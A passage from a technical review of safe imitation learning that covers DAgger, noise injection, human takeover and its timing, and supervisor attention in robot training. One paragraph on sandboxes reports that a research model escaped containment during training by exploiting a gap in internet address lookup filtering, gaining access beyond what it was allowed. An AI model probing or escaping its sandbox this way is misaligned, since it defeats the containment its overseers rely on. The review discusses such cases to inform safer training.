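Bad labels weaken the trained policy and so affect later rollouts, whereas a lack of authority to intervene leaves the current rollout in danger, however good the labels are. The slow replay helped the drone pilot give better labels after the flight, but preventing a crash required the power to take control or force a landing during it. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) likewise traces DAgger's safety risk on real robots to the expert's lack of full control.

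Letting the human take control does not guarantee good labels either. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They could take over at any time. The study scored each human action by how long the task would take to finish afterwards, relative to the best action according to a well-trained reference policy. A score of 1 is ideal. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91, while corrections averaged 3.16. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before.

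These people could see the effect of everything they did, so missing feedback cannot explain their poor corrections. Taking over a task in the middle of someone else's mistake seems to be difficult in itself, which may account for part of the gap that Laskey and colleagues found. The newer robot studies support the view that people's corrections are unreliable, but they weaken the case that lack of control is the only cause. None of them repeats Laskey and colleagues' comparison of labelling with direct control.

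The skill of the person giving corrections makes a large difference. Smith and colleagues also had 14 novices each supply corrections for either the cupboard or the almond task. With the novices' data for the almond task, full takeover reduced the policy's success rate to zero, and blended control gave smaller gains than it had with experts. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people redirected a moving robot by placing waypoints on its route. Experts led it away from trouble, while novices and people with moderate experience often placed the waypoints badly and caused detours. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human corrections vary in quality for humanoid robots, which are especially complex to control remotely.

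### Attention and workload

Supervisors also have to notice mistakes. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean paying attention for a long time to something that rarely calls for a response, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes its decline over time as well documented. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked twelve volunteers to check a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The events they had to judge came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after longer gaps and gave no answer in about 10% of cases.

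This resembles the later stages of training, when the learner rarely makes mistakes and the human has little to do except watch. Someone who labels every state live is never idle, which may help them stay alert. But they have to work out the next label while looking for danger, and the autopilot study did not test that combination.

Early in training, the learner makes many mistakes, and people miss some of them. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm to correct it. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of its 64 attempts for some participants and in 75% for others. Participants failed to correct 11.3% of the weaker robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the stronger robot's.

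Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they thought people would trust the strong robot too much. They suggest that people gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, by Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), the supervisor of a simulated car also sometimes waited to see whether it would recover. Participants in the robot-arm study also missed more mistakes in the first half of the session. If the same holds for labelling, people would miss the most mistakes in the first rounds, when the learner is most dangerous. This extrapolation is tentative, because the robot arm followed a script rather than learning, and each combination of conditions had only ten people.

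Seeing a failure may improve attention only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who checked AI agents' work on tasks that sometimes contained hidden defects. Right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. They often felt confident even when they had missed a defect.

Supervising can also feel easier than controlling. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people rated their workload at 18 on a standard questionnaire when they supervised a robot arm using eye tracking, and at 33 when they steered it with a joystick. Those supervisors directed the arm and saw it respond, so the result does not apply to people whose labels have no effect. The novices in the almond and cupboard tasks finished faster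 with blended control than with full takeover, but that study found no clear difference in how hard the work felt.

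## Collecting recovery data without letting an untrained learner act

DAgger puts a partly trained learner in control because ordinary demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes. But a person can demonstrate recoveries if small disturbances keep pushing the machine off course. If those demonstrations supply the missing data, the learner doesn't have to act until it has finished training.

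### Noise injection

In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a demonstrator does the task while a computer adds a small random error to each command before the machine carries it out. If the error pushes a robot arm to the left, the demonstrator has to bring it back, so the recording includes both the off-course state and the right response. The learner trains on the commands the demonstrator gave, not on the altered ones, so it learns the corrections without the errors.

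Ideally, the noise would resemble the finished learner's own mistakes. Nobody knows these before training, so DART estimates them in rounds.

1. Choose an initial noise level and a number α, which is a guess at the finished learner's total error over a rollout.
2. Record N demonstrations with noise at the current level.
3. Train a learner on all the demonstrations so far.
4. In each recorded state, compare the learner's choice with the demonstrator's. The machine does not carry out the learner's choices.
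5. Match the noise to these differences, then scale it so that its total size over a rollout equals α.
6. Go back to step 2. After K rounds, train the final learner on everything.

For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, step 5 has a simple formula. Let d be the difference between the two choices at one step, written as a column of numbers with one entry per control. Averaging d·dᵀ over all recorded steps gives a matrix Σ̂, whose diagonal holds the average squared error in each control. The noise for the next round has the covariance matrix

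Σ = α Σ̂ / (T · tr Σ̂),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal. If the average squared error is 0.04 for steering and 0.01 for speed, four fifths of the noise goes into steering.

The theory behind DART is fairly weak. Laskey and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the learner's total error on its own rollouts differs from its error on the noisy demonstrations by at most T√(KL/2), where KL measures how different the two sets of rollouts are. Without noise, KL is infinite if the learner does anything the demonstrator never would. Gaussian noise makes KL finite by making every action possible. But the error at each step is at most 1, so the difference can't exceed T, and the bound is only informative when KL is below 2. The proof also assumes that noise does not change how the demonstrator acts, which may be false for people.

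The experiments are more convincing. On four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the demonstrator, DART's learners did as well as DAgger's. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the reward for the policies DAgger ran was over 80% lower than the demonstrator's. Laskey and colleagues did not count falls.

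### How much noise is safe

In DART's test with people, four participants with robotics experience taught a Toyota robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more without noise and 30 at each of two noise levels, set by α. The resulting policies succeeded in 49% of tests without noise, 79% when α was three times the squared error measured after the first 10 demonstrations, and 72% when it was six times that error. The stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators to handle, though with only four people the difference between 79% and 72% could be chance.

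More noise teaches the learner to recover from larger deviations, but it also brings the machine closer to states it cannot recover from. Suppose a demonstrator steers a cart along a path 50 cm from a drop. At each step, noise shifts the cart sideways, and the demonstrator returns it to the path before the next step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 95% of the recoveries start within 20 cm of the path, and the chance of any fall in 100 runs of 100 steps is about 0.3%. Doubling the standard deviation widens that range to 40 cm, but about 46 of the 100 runs would end in a fall.

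Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so even a low setting carries some risk of a large disturbance. Engineers can cap each disturbance at a size the demonstrator can correct in time. Several capped disturbances in the same direction can still add up if the demonstrator reacts slowly, so this method also depends on human attention. The human's correction does move the machine, however, unlike in label-only supervision.

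### Disturbances that resemble the learner's mistakes

Random noise often disturbs movements that hardly affect the task. In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, Li and colleagues replaced it with disturbances from the second policy described earlier. That policy learns to help the human finish the task, but at first it does this badly, and the human has to correct its mistakes. Because it learns from the same growing dataset and towards the same goal as the final learner will, Li and colleagues expect the two to make similar mistakes.

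Each disturbance could move the arm at most about 3 mm per control step, or 15 mm over its five steps if the human did not correct it.

Three trained operators collected data for three tasks on a real robot arm: balancing two cubes on a third, feeding a USB-C cable through a narrow hole, and pulling a key off a keyboard. Li and colleagues repeated the collection nine times for the cubes and five times for each of the other tasks, and they tested every resulting policy 20 times. The table gives success rates for the cloned policies and for the human-controlled runs that supplied their data.

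| Task | Policy, no disturbance | Policy, random noise | Policy, learned disturbance | Collection, no disturbance | Collection, random noise | Collection, learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 37% | 48% | 66% | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Cubes | 38% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 45% | 54% |
| Key | 63% | 69% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 94% |

Policies that also learned from rewards in the recorded data showed a similar pattern. With learned disturbances, they succeeded in 67%, 59% and 84% of tests, compared with 35%, 42% and 81% without them. The differences for the key task are small enough to be due to chance.

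The learned disturbances probably worked better because they produced corrections where the task was hardest. With them, most corrections in the cube task came while the robot was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures happen. With random noise, many came afterwards, while the arm was moving away.

At the start of collection, when the second policy's adjustments were almost random, the success rate was modestly below that of ordinary demonstrations. It later rose above it. DAgger has the same early danger, but this method caps the adjustments and requires a human at the controls throughout. Li and colleagues did not compare it with DAgger, so the results don't show whether it can replace learner rollouts.

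### When ordinary demonstrations are enough

Disturbing the demonstrator is only worthwhile if ordinary demonstrations fall short, and the T²ε bound makes them look worse than they often are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains a learner to give high probability to the demonstrated actions. Language models usually train this way. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

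J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the highest total cost a rollout can have, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent. The rollout length T does not appear.

The proof treats each rollout as a whole instead of step by step. The learner and the demonstrator visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Recorded demonstrations can therefore be used to estimate how often the learner will disagree with the demonstrator when it acts alone. A rollout with no disagreement is as good as the demonstrator's, and any other rollout is worse by at most R. Longer rollouts give the learner more chances to make a mistake, but they also make each demonstration more informative about the right policy.

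If costs build up at every step, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does when mistakes are easy to repair. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this bound for every kind of learner.

The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the T² dependence can return. The error also shrinks more slowly with n if the demonstrator's choices are partly random. Longer rollouts did not noticeably increase the error in tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

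Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee may require far too much data for a dangerous task. Suppose a fall carries a penalty of 1 and everything else 0, the demonstrator never falls, and the learner can represent a million policies. With 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the bound allows a fall in about 1.5% of rollouts. Lowering the bound to 0.01 expected falls over 200 rollouts would take about 3 million demonstrations. This is a worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer. But cloning only postpones the learner's first run, which can still be dangerous.

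### Why continuous actions are harder

Counting disagreements works for moves in a game or words in a text, but not for steering angles. If the demonstrator steers by 10 degrees and the learner by 10.01, this counts as a disagreement, even though the difference hardly matters. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the size of a learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, yet the learner almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so the guarantee from Foster and colleagues is of no use.

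Small differences can also grow exponentially, even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance quickly fade by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this by constructing problems in which a smooth learner that chooses one action at a time can have a rollout error proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200.

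The proof uses two machines whose demonstrations don't give the learner enough information to tell the machines apart. Each machine has its own demonstrator, who keeps it steady but would make the other machine unstable. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would not imitate either demonstrator. A learner that imitates well therefore risks making one machine unstable, so that small errors keep growing.

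The problem is worse when the machine is unstable, like a pole balanced on its end. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in this case, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Plain cloning can avoid it, however, if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states and the demonstrator keeps the machine stable. The learner may not have to act to provide that spread.

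### Action chunking and one-off noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two simple techniques can prevent this exponential growth.

In action chunking, the learner observes the state once, chooses several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. If the machine is stable, chunks above a certain length keep the rollout error within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the rollout is. During a chunk, the machine's stability dampens errors, whereas a flawed policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying them. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a separate controller steers them to each target position. Chunking was disastrous for a simulated running robot without such a controller. It is also riskier near people,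 since the machine won't react to someone stepping in its way until the chunk ends.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend noise injection for unstable machines. Their version mixes ordinary demonstrations with disturbed ones, caps the noise, and collects everything before training starts. They proved that the ratio of rollout error to error on the mixed data then grows at most in proportion to T. On simulated robots, this did about as well as DAgger and DART. As in DART, the learner must train on the commands the demonstrator intended, since training on the disturbed commands gave catastrophic results.

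Plain noise of equal strength in every control did badly in the DART experiments. The strength of the noise may explain why Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues got different results. A setting they call sizable moved each control by only about 0.4, while Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 in the DART experiments. Mixing in undisturbed runs also helps, because noise makes the demonstrator drift from the usual path.

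The proof assumes that the machine and the demonstrator's policy respond smoothly to small changes, which is false when a gripper suddenly touches an object. It also assumes that the demonstrator can recover from the disturbances, which is false when a cart goes over a drop.

### Which tasks still need learner-visited states

These results suggest that many robots can learn without DAgger's risky rollouts. The strongest remaining argument for such rollouts is that they can help learners that can't fully copy the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate, but correcting a mistake at the second step is easy. Cloning needs a huge number of demonstrations to learn the first action, while DAgger can get that action wrong and quickly learn the correction.

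Language models show the same pattern. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to copy an improved version of itself. Training on the teacher's recorded answers was enough to match the teacher, and having the teacher score the student's own answers brought no gain. When the teacher was a different, much stronger model, training on recorded answers fell well short. They also proved that learning from the student's own answers can help even in one-step tasks, where errors have no time to compound.

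In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found a related advantage for small networks that copy larger ones. Such a learner may be able to represent how good each action is in the long run, even if it can't represent the demonstrator's exact choices. Their method uses this ability by asking the demonstrator for actions in states the learner visits. It beat cloning and DAgger in simulation, with the largest gains when the learner was much smaller than the demonstrator. They proved that learning from demonstrations alone can't provide this benefit in general. A robot may be in a similar position if its camera shows less of the scene than the human sees.

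Small disturbances also reach only states near the demonstrations. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the planner jumped over obstacles so early that slight noise might never have left Mario standing against one. A human could start a demonstration from that position, but only if someone had thought of it first.

When a cloned policy fails, Gao and colleagues recommend checking data coverage, chunk length and training choices before blaming imitation from recordings. These checks are also safer than starting with learner rollouts.

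### Simulators and sandboxes

If the learner does have to act, a simulator makes its failures cheap. The hundreds of simulated crashes in the SimLingo experiments harmed nobody.

An accurate simulator would also remove the obstacle that Simchowitz and colleagues identified, because their result depends on the learner not knowing how the machine responds to the learner's actions. If engineers knew this exactly, they could consider only policies that keep the machine stable, although finding one might take a lot of computation. With an inaccurate simulator, the problem remains, because a policy that is stable in the simulator can be unstable on the real machine.

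*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) points out that simulators trained on data that stays close to the demonstrations contain little information about how to recover. To collect that information, the paper sends a separate exploring policy into states that are relevant to the task but that the simulator predicts poorly. This improved imitation on two simulated benchmarks. On a physical machine, though, the exploring policy would have to visit those states for real, so someone would still need to make that exploration safe.

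For software agents, a sandbox (a closed computing environment) can serve the same purpose as long as it stays closed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). The model had found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access, a change Campbell reported in October (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). The incident involved the same need to contain a model's actions during training, though it was not a case of imitation learning. Removing live access makes the sandbox safer but makes practice less realistic for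 agents that will later use the internet.

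## Letting the human take over

When a learner controls a real machine, the most direct protection is to let the human's corrections take effect on the machine. The pilot who trained the drone among plastic trees could do this through an addition to DAgger. Kelly and colleagues built the whole HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) algorithm around this ability.

### How HG-DAgger works

1. Record demonstrations and train a first learner on them by behavioural cloning.
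2. Let the learner drive while the human watches.
3. When the human judges that the state has become unsafe, the human takes control and steers back to a safe state. The learner has no influence during this time.
4. Record the human's actions during the recovery, and nothing else.
5. When the human gives control back, the learner drives on.
6. After a set number of rollouts, add the recordings to the dataset, train the next learner on all of it, and go back to step 2.

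Let P be the set of states that the human considers safe. The gating function g(x) is 0 while the state x is in P and 1 when it is not. The policy that drives in round i is then

πᵢ(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_Nᵢ(o),

where π_H is the human's policy, π_Nᵢ is the current learner, and o is what the learner can observe of the state x. The formula keeps o and x apart because a driver can see, hear and feel things that the learner's sensors miss.

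This looks like DAgger's random mixture with g in place of β, except that g depends on the state, so the human has control where they think it matters. However, P exists only in the supervisor's judgement and may change when the supervisor gets tired.

When the human takes over, the car responds to every command they give. They get the feedback that is missing when they only label, without the lag that random mixing causes. Takeover also brings training closer to the definition of recoverability, in which the demonstrator acts after the learner's mistake, but the human's reaction time keeps the match from being exact. If the human needs a second to react and the system makes five decisions a second, the learner takes about five more actions before the human takes over.

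That delay also affects the data. In label-only supervision, the human can label the state in which the learner went wrong. In HG-DAgger, the first label comes after the human has noticed the mistake and reacted, so the new data include examples of recovering from the mistake but not of avoiding it. The learner has to learn how to avoid it from the original demonstrations.

### The driving experiment

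Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The stationary cars were about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. A human driver supplied 10,000 labels for an initial cloned policy. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger then each improved this policy over five epochs (rounds of data collection and training). Each method added 2,000 labels per epoch, except that HG-DAgger used fewer in the last epoch because the learner rarely needed correcting by then.

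HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other methods in simulation. The team also trained policies on a real car and tested them on five obstacle layouts.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover the first 5,000 samples for each method, or about one kilometre of driving, judging by the published rates per metre. A kilometre without a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometre, so this test can't show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. The difference in road departures between HG-DAgger and cloning is harder to attribute to chance, though several departures may have had the same cause. Kelly and colleagues say that the data are too few for firm conclusions.

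The driver who corrected the learner could see the simulated obstacles. This driver took over by turning an extra steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. A separate safety driver watched throughout and could have prevented an accident if the first driver had missed a real danger. The algorithm itself does not include this backup.

Goecks and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on a simulated quadrotor that had to land within half a metre of the centre of a pad. A person first demonstrated landings, then watched the learner and held down a joystick trigger to take over. The learner retrained as corrections came in. It needed 32% less data on average than a learner trained on demonstrations alone, and it landed successfully more often with the same amount of human interaction.

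### How quickly the human has to act

Takeover protects the machine only if the human can notice the problem, react and get an effective recovery under way before the point of no return:

t_notice + t_react + t_recover < t_left.

Here t_left is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the point of no return, and t_recover is the time the human needs to settle into control and find a manoeuvre that works. t_recover excludes the time taken by the manoeuvre itself, such as braking, because the point of no return already allows for it.

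Suppose a learner drives at 5 metres per second towards a stationary car, and the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 2.5 metres, so if only braking can prevent a collision, the point of no return is 2.5 metres from the obstacle. If the human needs one second to notice and react, the car travels another 5 metres in that time, so the danger must be visible from at least 7.5 metres away. If the learner has been steering clear of the obstacle and suddenly turns towards it from 6 metres, the human starts braking with 1 metre left and the cars collide.

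Half a second of fumbling with the controls adds another 2.5 metres to the distance needed. At a higher speed of 10 metres per second, the one-second reaction takes up 10 metres and braking another 10, so the minimum distance rises from 7.5 metres to 20.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable for domains where the human can't quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. A supervisor can compensate for slow reactions by taking over earlier, before the learner does anything wrong. This takes more human effort and keeps the learner out of some of the states where it most needs corrections.

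### The cart with a supervisor

Without a supervisor, the cart near the drop had an 86% chance of at least one fall during training. If a human catches 90% of would-be falls and hands control back each time the cart is safe, the expected number of falls drops from about 1.9 to 0.2, but the chance of at least one is still about 18%. To lower that chance to 1%, the human would have to catch 99.5% of would-be falls.

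A catch rate of 90% is not especially pessimistic. The people who supervised the weaker robot arm in the shape-sorting study missed slightly more than a tenth of its mistakes, and that task was slower than driving. Paying more attention helps only up to a point. If one would-be fall in twenty develops too fast for any human to stop, the chance of losing the cart is still almost 10%, even with a supervisor who never looks away.

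Counts from real training are rare, but *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides one. A robot arm learned to push a plug into a partly hidden socket. A trained imitation policy produced the main movements, and a small second policy learned to adjust them. A human could nudge the arm, or trigger a reset if it was in a dangerous or hopeless position that no nudge would fix. The arm also stopped automatically when it met too much force or reached a joint limit. There were 15 of these automatic stops in an hour of training without a human and two in an hour with one.

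That is an 87% reduction, close to the cart supervisor's 90%. It comes from only one hour of each kind, and part of it may be due to faster learning, since the human's corrections also trained the policy. The automatic system caught what the human had missed, so the emergency stops were not catastrophes. A human-triggered reset works only while the machine is in a state from which someone can reset it, so it would not help a cart that had already gone over the edge.

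### Getting more out of each takeover

HG-DAgger copies the human's recovery and discards everything the learner did. The Sirius system, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, designed for robots that keep learning while they work, also uses the timing of the takeover. It treats the robot's actions just before a takeover as low in quality, since the human presumably stepped in because of them. Training is then a weighted form of cloning, which maximises the average of

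w(s, a) · log π(a|s).

Sirius gives a high weight w to the human's takeovers and a low one to the moments that led up to them. It improved success by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots compared with the best earlier methods.

Sirius still imitates, so the quality of its data limits its policy. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which combines takeover with reinforcement learning. The robots start with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practise, while a human takes over with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. A classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots could assemble a timing belt or whip a block out of a Jenga tower almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as imitation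 policies trained on the same amount of human data and worked 1.8 times faster.

The reward lets a policy become better than its supervisor, but trial and error also involves random actions. Luo and colleagues therefore relied for safety on both the human and a low-level controller that was safe enough for random exploration. In tasks that involve contact, the controller limits the commands that reach the arm.

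Takeovers don't always show how to do the task. A human in a hurry may just pull the robot away from danger, which is good for safety but may be a bad example to copy. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested how much this matters for a robot arm that learned to move a sandbag. In one version, the human's takeovers brought the arm back near the path it should have followed. In the other, they only moved it out of unsafe regions. A method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the human's corrections succeeded 66% of the time with the first kind of takeover and 30% with the second.

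Their own method dropped less, from 68% to 52%. It treats each takeover as a preference for the human's action over the robot's proposed action. The learner moves towards the human's action and away from the robot's, but less strongly where its own estimates no longer favour the human's. Under ordinary takeovers, this method succeeded in 100% of tests at pressing a bell, compared with 98% for HIL-SERL and 64% for HG-DAgger. At pushing a ball, the rates were 70%, 36% and 26%. On the sandbag task, HIL-SERL succeeded in 16% of tests and HG-DAgger in 12%.

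### The moment of switching

People rarely take control smoothly. In *ROVE*, an operator takes over a humanoid robot using motion-capture equipment and a headset. The system pauses the robot while the operator copies its posture, but even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or spend time adapting before they make progress. The policy trained with HG-DAgger learned these hesitations along with the recoveries. It did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations on both test tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster.

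*ROVE* separates the hesitant stretch from the useful recovery and estimates which actions lead to success. Over three rounds, it raised the success rate from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. In another comparison on the whiteboard task, placing the boundary at the start of the takeover instead of the end of the hesitation reduced success from 65% to 50%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers a fleet of 96 robots, runs HG-DAgger on several robots at once and also filters out hesitant or abrupt actions around the switch.

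The humanoid is much easier to supervise safely because it can pause. It can stand at a whiteboard while the operator gets ready to take over, so t_recover hardly matters. A car at speed or a drone in forward flight can't wait like that.

Better hardware can shorten the switch to human control. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the human steers with a small control arm. This arm follows the robot's movements while the learner acts, so it is already in a matching position when the human takes over. The human can also scale movements up for speed or down for precision.

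They tested the device on placing a disk over a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. Policies trained on corrections from the device succeeded in 86% of 50 tests, compared with 74% for corrections given with virtual-reality controllers and 66% with a keyboard. Training on the same number of extra full demonstrations instead gave 60%, and the demonstrations took about twice as long to collect. For sorting cubes, the device was hardly better than virtual reality, at 64% against 62%. These tests measured how well the corrections trained a policy, so they don't show whether easier switching prevents accidents.

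### Warning the human before a mistake

Another way to satisfy the timing condition is to show the human what the learner is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that draws the robot's planned movement in the space around it. Each plan covers the next 1.5 seconds, and the robot makes a new one every half second. An operator who needs a second to react therefore has up to half a second to spare if the mistake appears at the far end of the plan. But if a new plan goes wrong almost immediately, the preview gives hardly any warning.

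While the human is in control, the system keeps computing what the learner would do next. It pairs each rejected plan with what the human did from the same position, and trains the learner to prefer the human's actions. Across the tested tasks, this raised average success from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a larger pretrained one.

This gain depended on the learner using the rejected plans as well as the early corrections. When it used both, early takeovers did better than late ones on all four tasks. When it simply copied the corrections, early takeovers gave 40% success at folding a towel and late ones 48%, but for putting a lemon in a drawer, early takeovers gave 36% and late ones 20%. Policies trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing off when nothing had gone wrong.

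Each of these success rates comes from 25 tests. The method was also sensitive to its data, and its success rate fell to between 0% and 20% when Jiang and colleagues mixed early and late corrections. The experiments measured finished policies, so the claim that previews make training safer depends on the timing argument.

### One person watching several robots

Supervising every robot closely is expensive. *HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches them all, resets them, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help. A prediction model can also trigger this alert. A second person then takes over that robot remotely. The floor operator watches the policy for long periods and so learns when it is likely to fail.

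Taking over in time is much harder with twelve robots than with one. If the floor operator looked at each robot for a second in turn, each would go unwatched for eleven seconds at a time, and the remote operator would still need time to get oriented after an alarm. This can work for a robot arm that can safely stop and wait, but not for the car that has to be stopped within a second.

The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that supervising more robots increases people's workload and can reduce their situational awareness, and that more automation may make them complacent. It also discusses Fleet-DAgger, which directs human attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. Fleet-DAgger assumes that supervisors can switch between robots instantly and ignores network delays.

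One person can watch more robots if each needs less help. *ARMADA* (2025) combines human takeover with automatic failure detection. After two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher rate. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second program to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with the human as a backup.

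A falling intervention rate may mean that the robot is making fewer mistakes or that the human is missing more of them. Gao and colleagues point out that a lower rate need not mean improvement if failures have increased.

### What it means when the human does nothing

Unlike in label-only supervision, where the human labels every state, a human who takes over gives no feedback on most states. For those states, the recording is the same whether the human approved of the learner's action, thought it wrong but harmless, or was looking elsewhere. How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the training method treats the learner's own actions.

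| Method | Robot actions that led to a takeover | Robot actions the human left alone |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Sirius (Liu and colleagues) | Gives them a low weight | Copies them, with less weight than takeovers |
| OHP-RL (Mo and colleagues) | Moves away from the actions the human replaced | Learns mainly from the task reward |

HG-DAgger avoids the ambiguity by recording nothing while the learner drives, but it gives up a lot of data. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, explicitly assume that any action the human leaves alone is acceptable. Their method gives the human's actions a value of +1 and the actions the human overrides −1. It estimates the value of the remaining actions from what happened next, rather than copying them.

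In tests of this method, after about seven minutes of human supervision, a delivery robot drove down a corridor and, in all 20 trials, stopped for a person who suddenly stepped in front of it. A cloned policy stopped correctly in 60% of trials. But staying attentive for seven minutes is much easier than staying attentive for a whole working day.

If 5% of a learner's actions are bad and the supervisor misses one in ten of those, about five in every thousand of the actions left alone are bad, and a method that copies them all learns from those mistakes. The missed mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Many will be hard to see or happen too fast to catch, and the learner gets no correction for them.

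People also step in for reasons other than danger. The eight supervisors in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress. A robot moving quickly towards a hazard is still making progress, so it may not prompt them to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, the timing of interventions depended on the operator's experience and, more strongly, on the kind of situation. A lack of intervention can therefore mean different things depending on whether the supervisor is an expert or a novice.

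Even with a perfectly attentive supervisor, a learner can avoid interventions without doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a learner that is supposed to land a craft, which can avoid interventions by landing well or by never going near the ground. Avoiding interventions therefore rules out some policies but doesn't identify the right one, so the paper's method also uses the policy from before the interventions as a guide.

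Better records would remove part of the ambiguity. Gao and colleagues recommend logging who was in control at each moment, what triggered each takeover, and both what the learner proposed and what the machine did. If a robot misses a mug, then finishes the job after a human corrects its reach, the log should record an assisted success.

Such a log still doesn't show whether the human was watching during the quiet stretches. Eye tracking might help. One study covered in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* combined it with people's behaviour during the task to judge whether their awareness was high or low. The judgements were right 74% of the time in a simulation with two robots. That is too unreliable to treat silence as approval when a single missed mistake could be catastrophic.

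## Letting the learner hand over control when it is unsure

Takeover works only while someone is watching, and people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. A handover system instead monitors a computed score and gives the human control only when the score crosses a threshold. Between handovers, the human can do other work or look after other robots.

Such an alarm can call the human when the learner would have coped (a false alarm), which wastes the human's effort, or leave the learner in control when it can't cope (a missed alarm), which is unsafe. With a given score, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so most of the research has tried to find better scores.

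### Predicting disagreement

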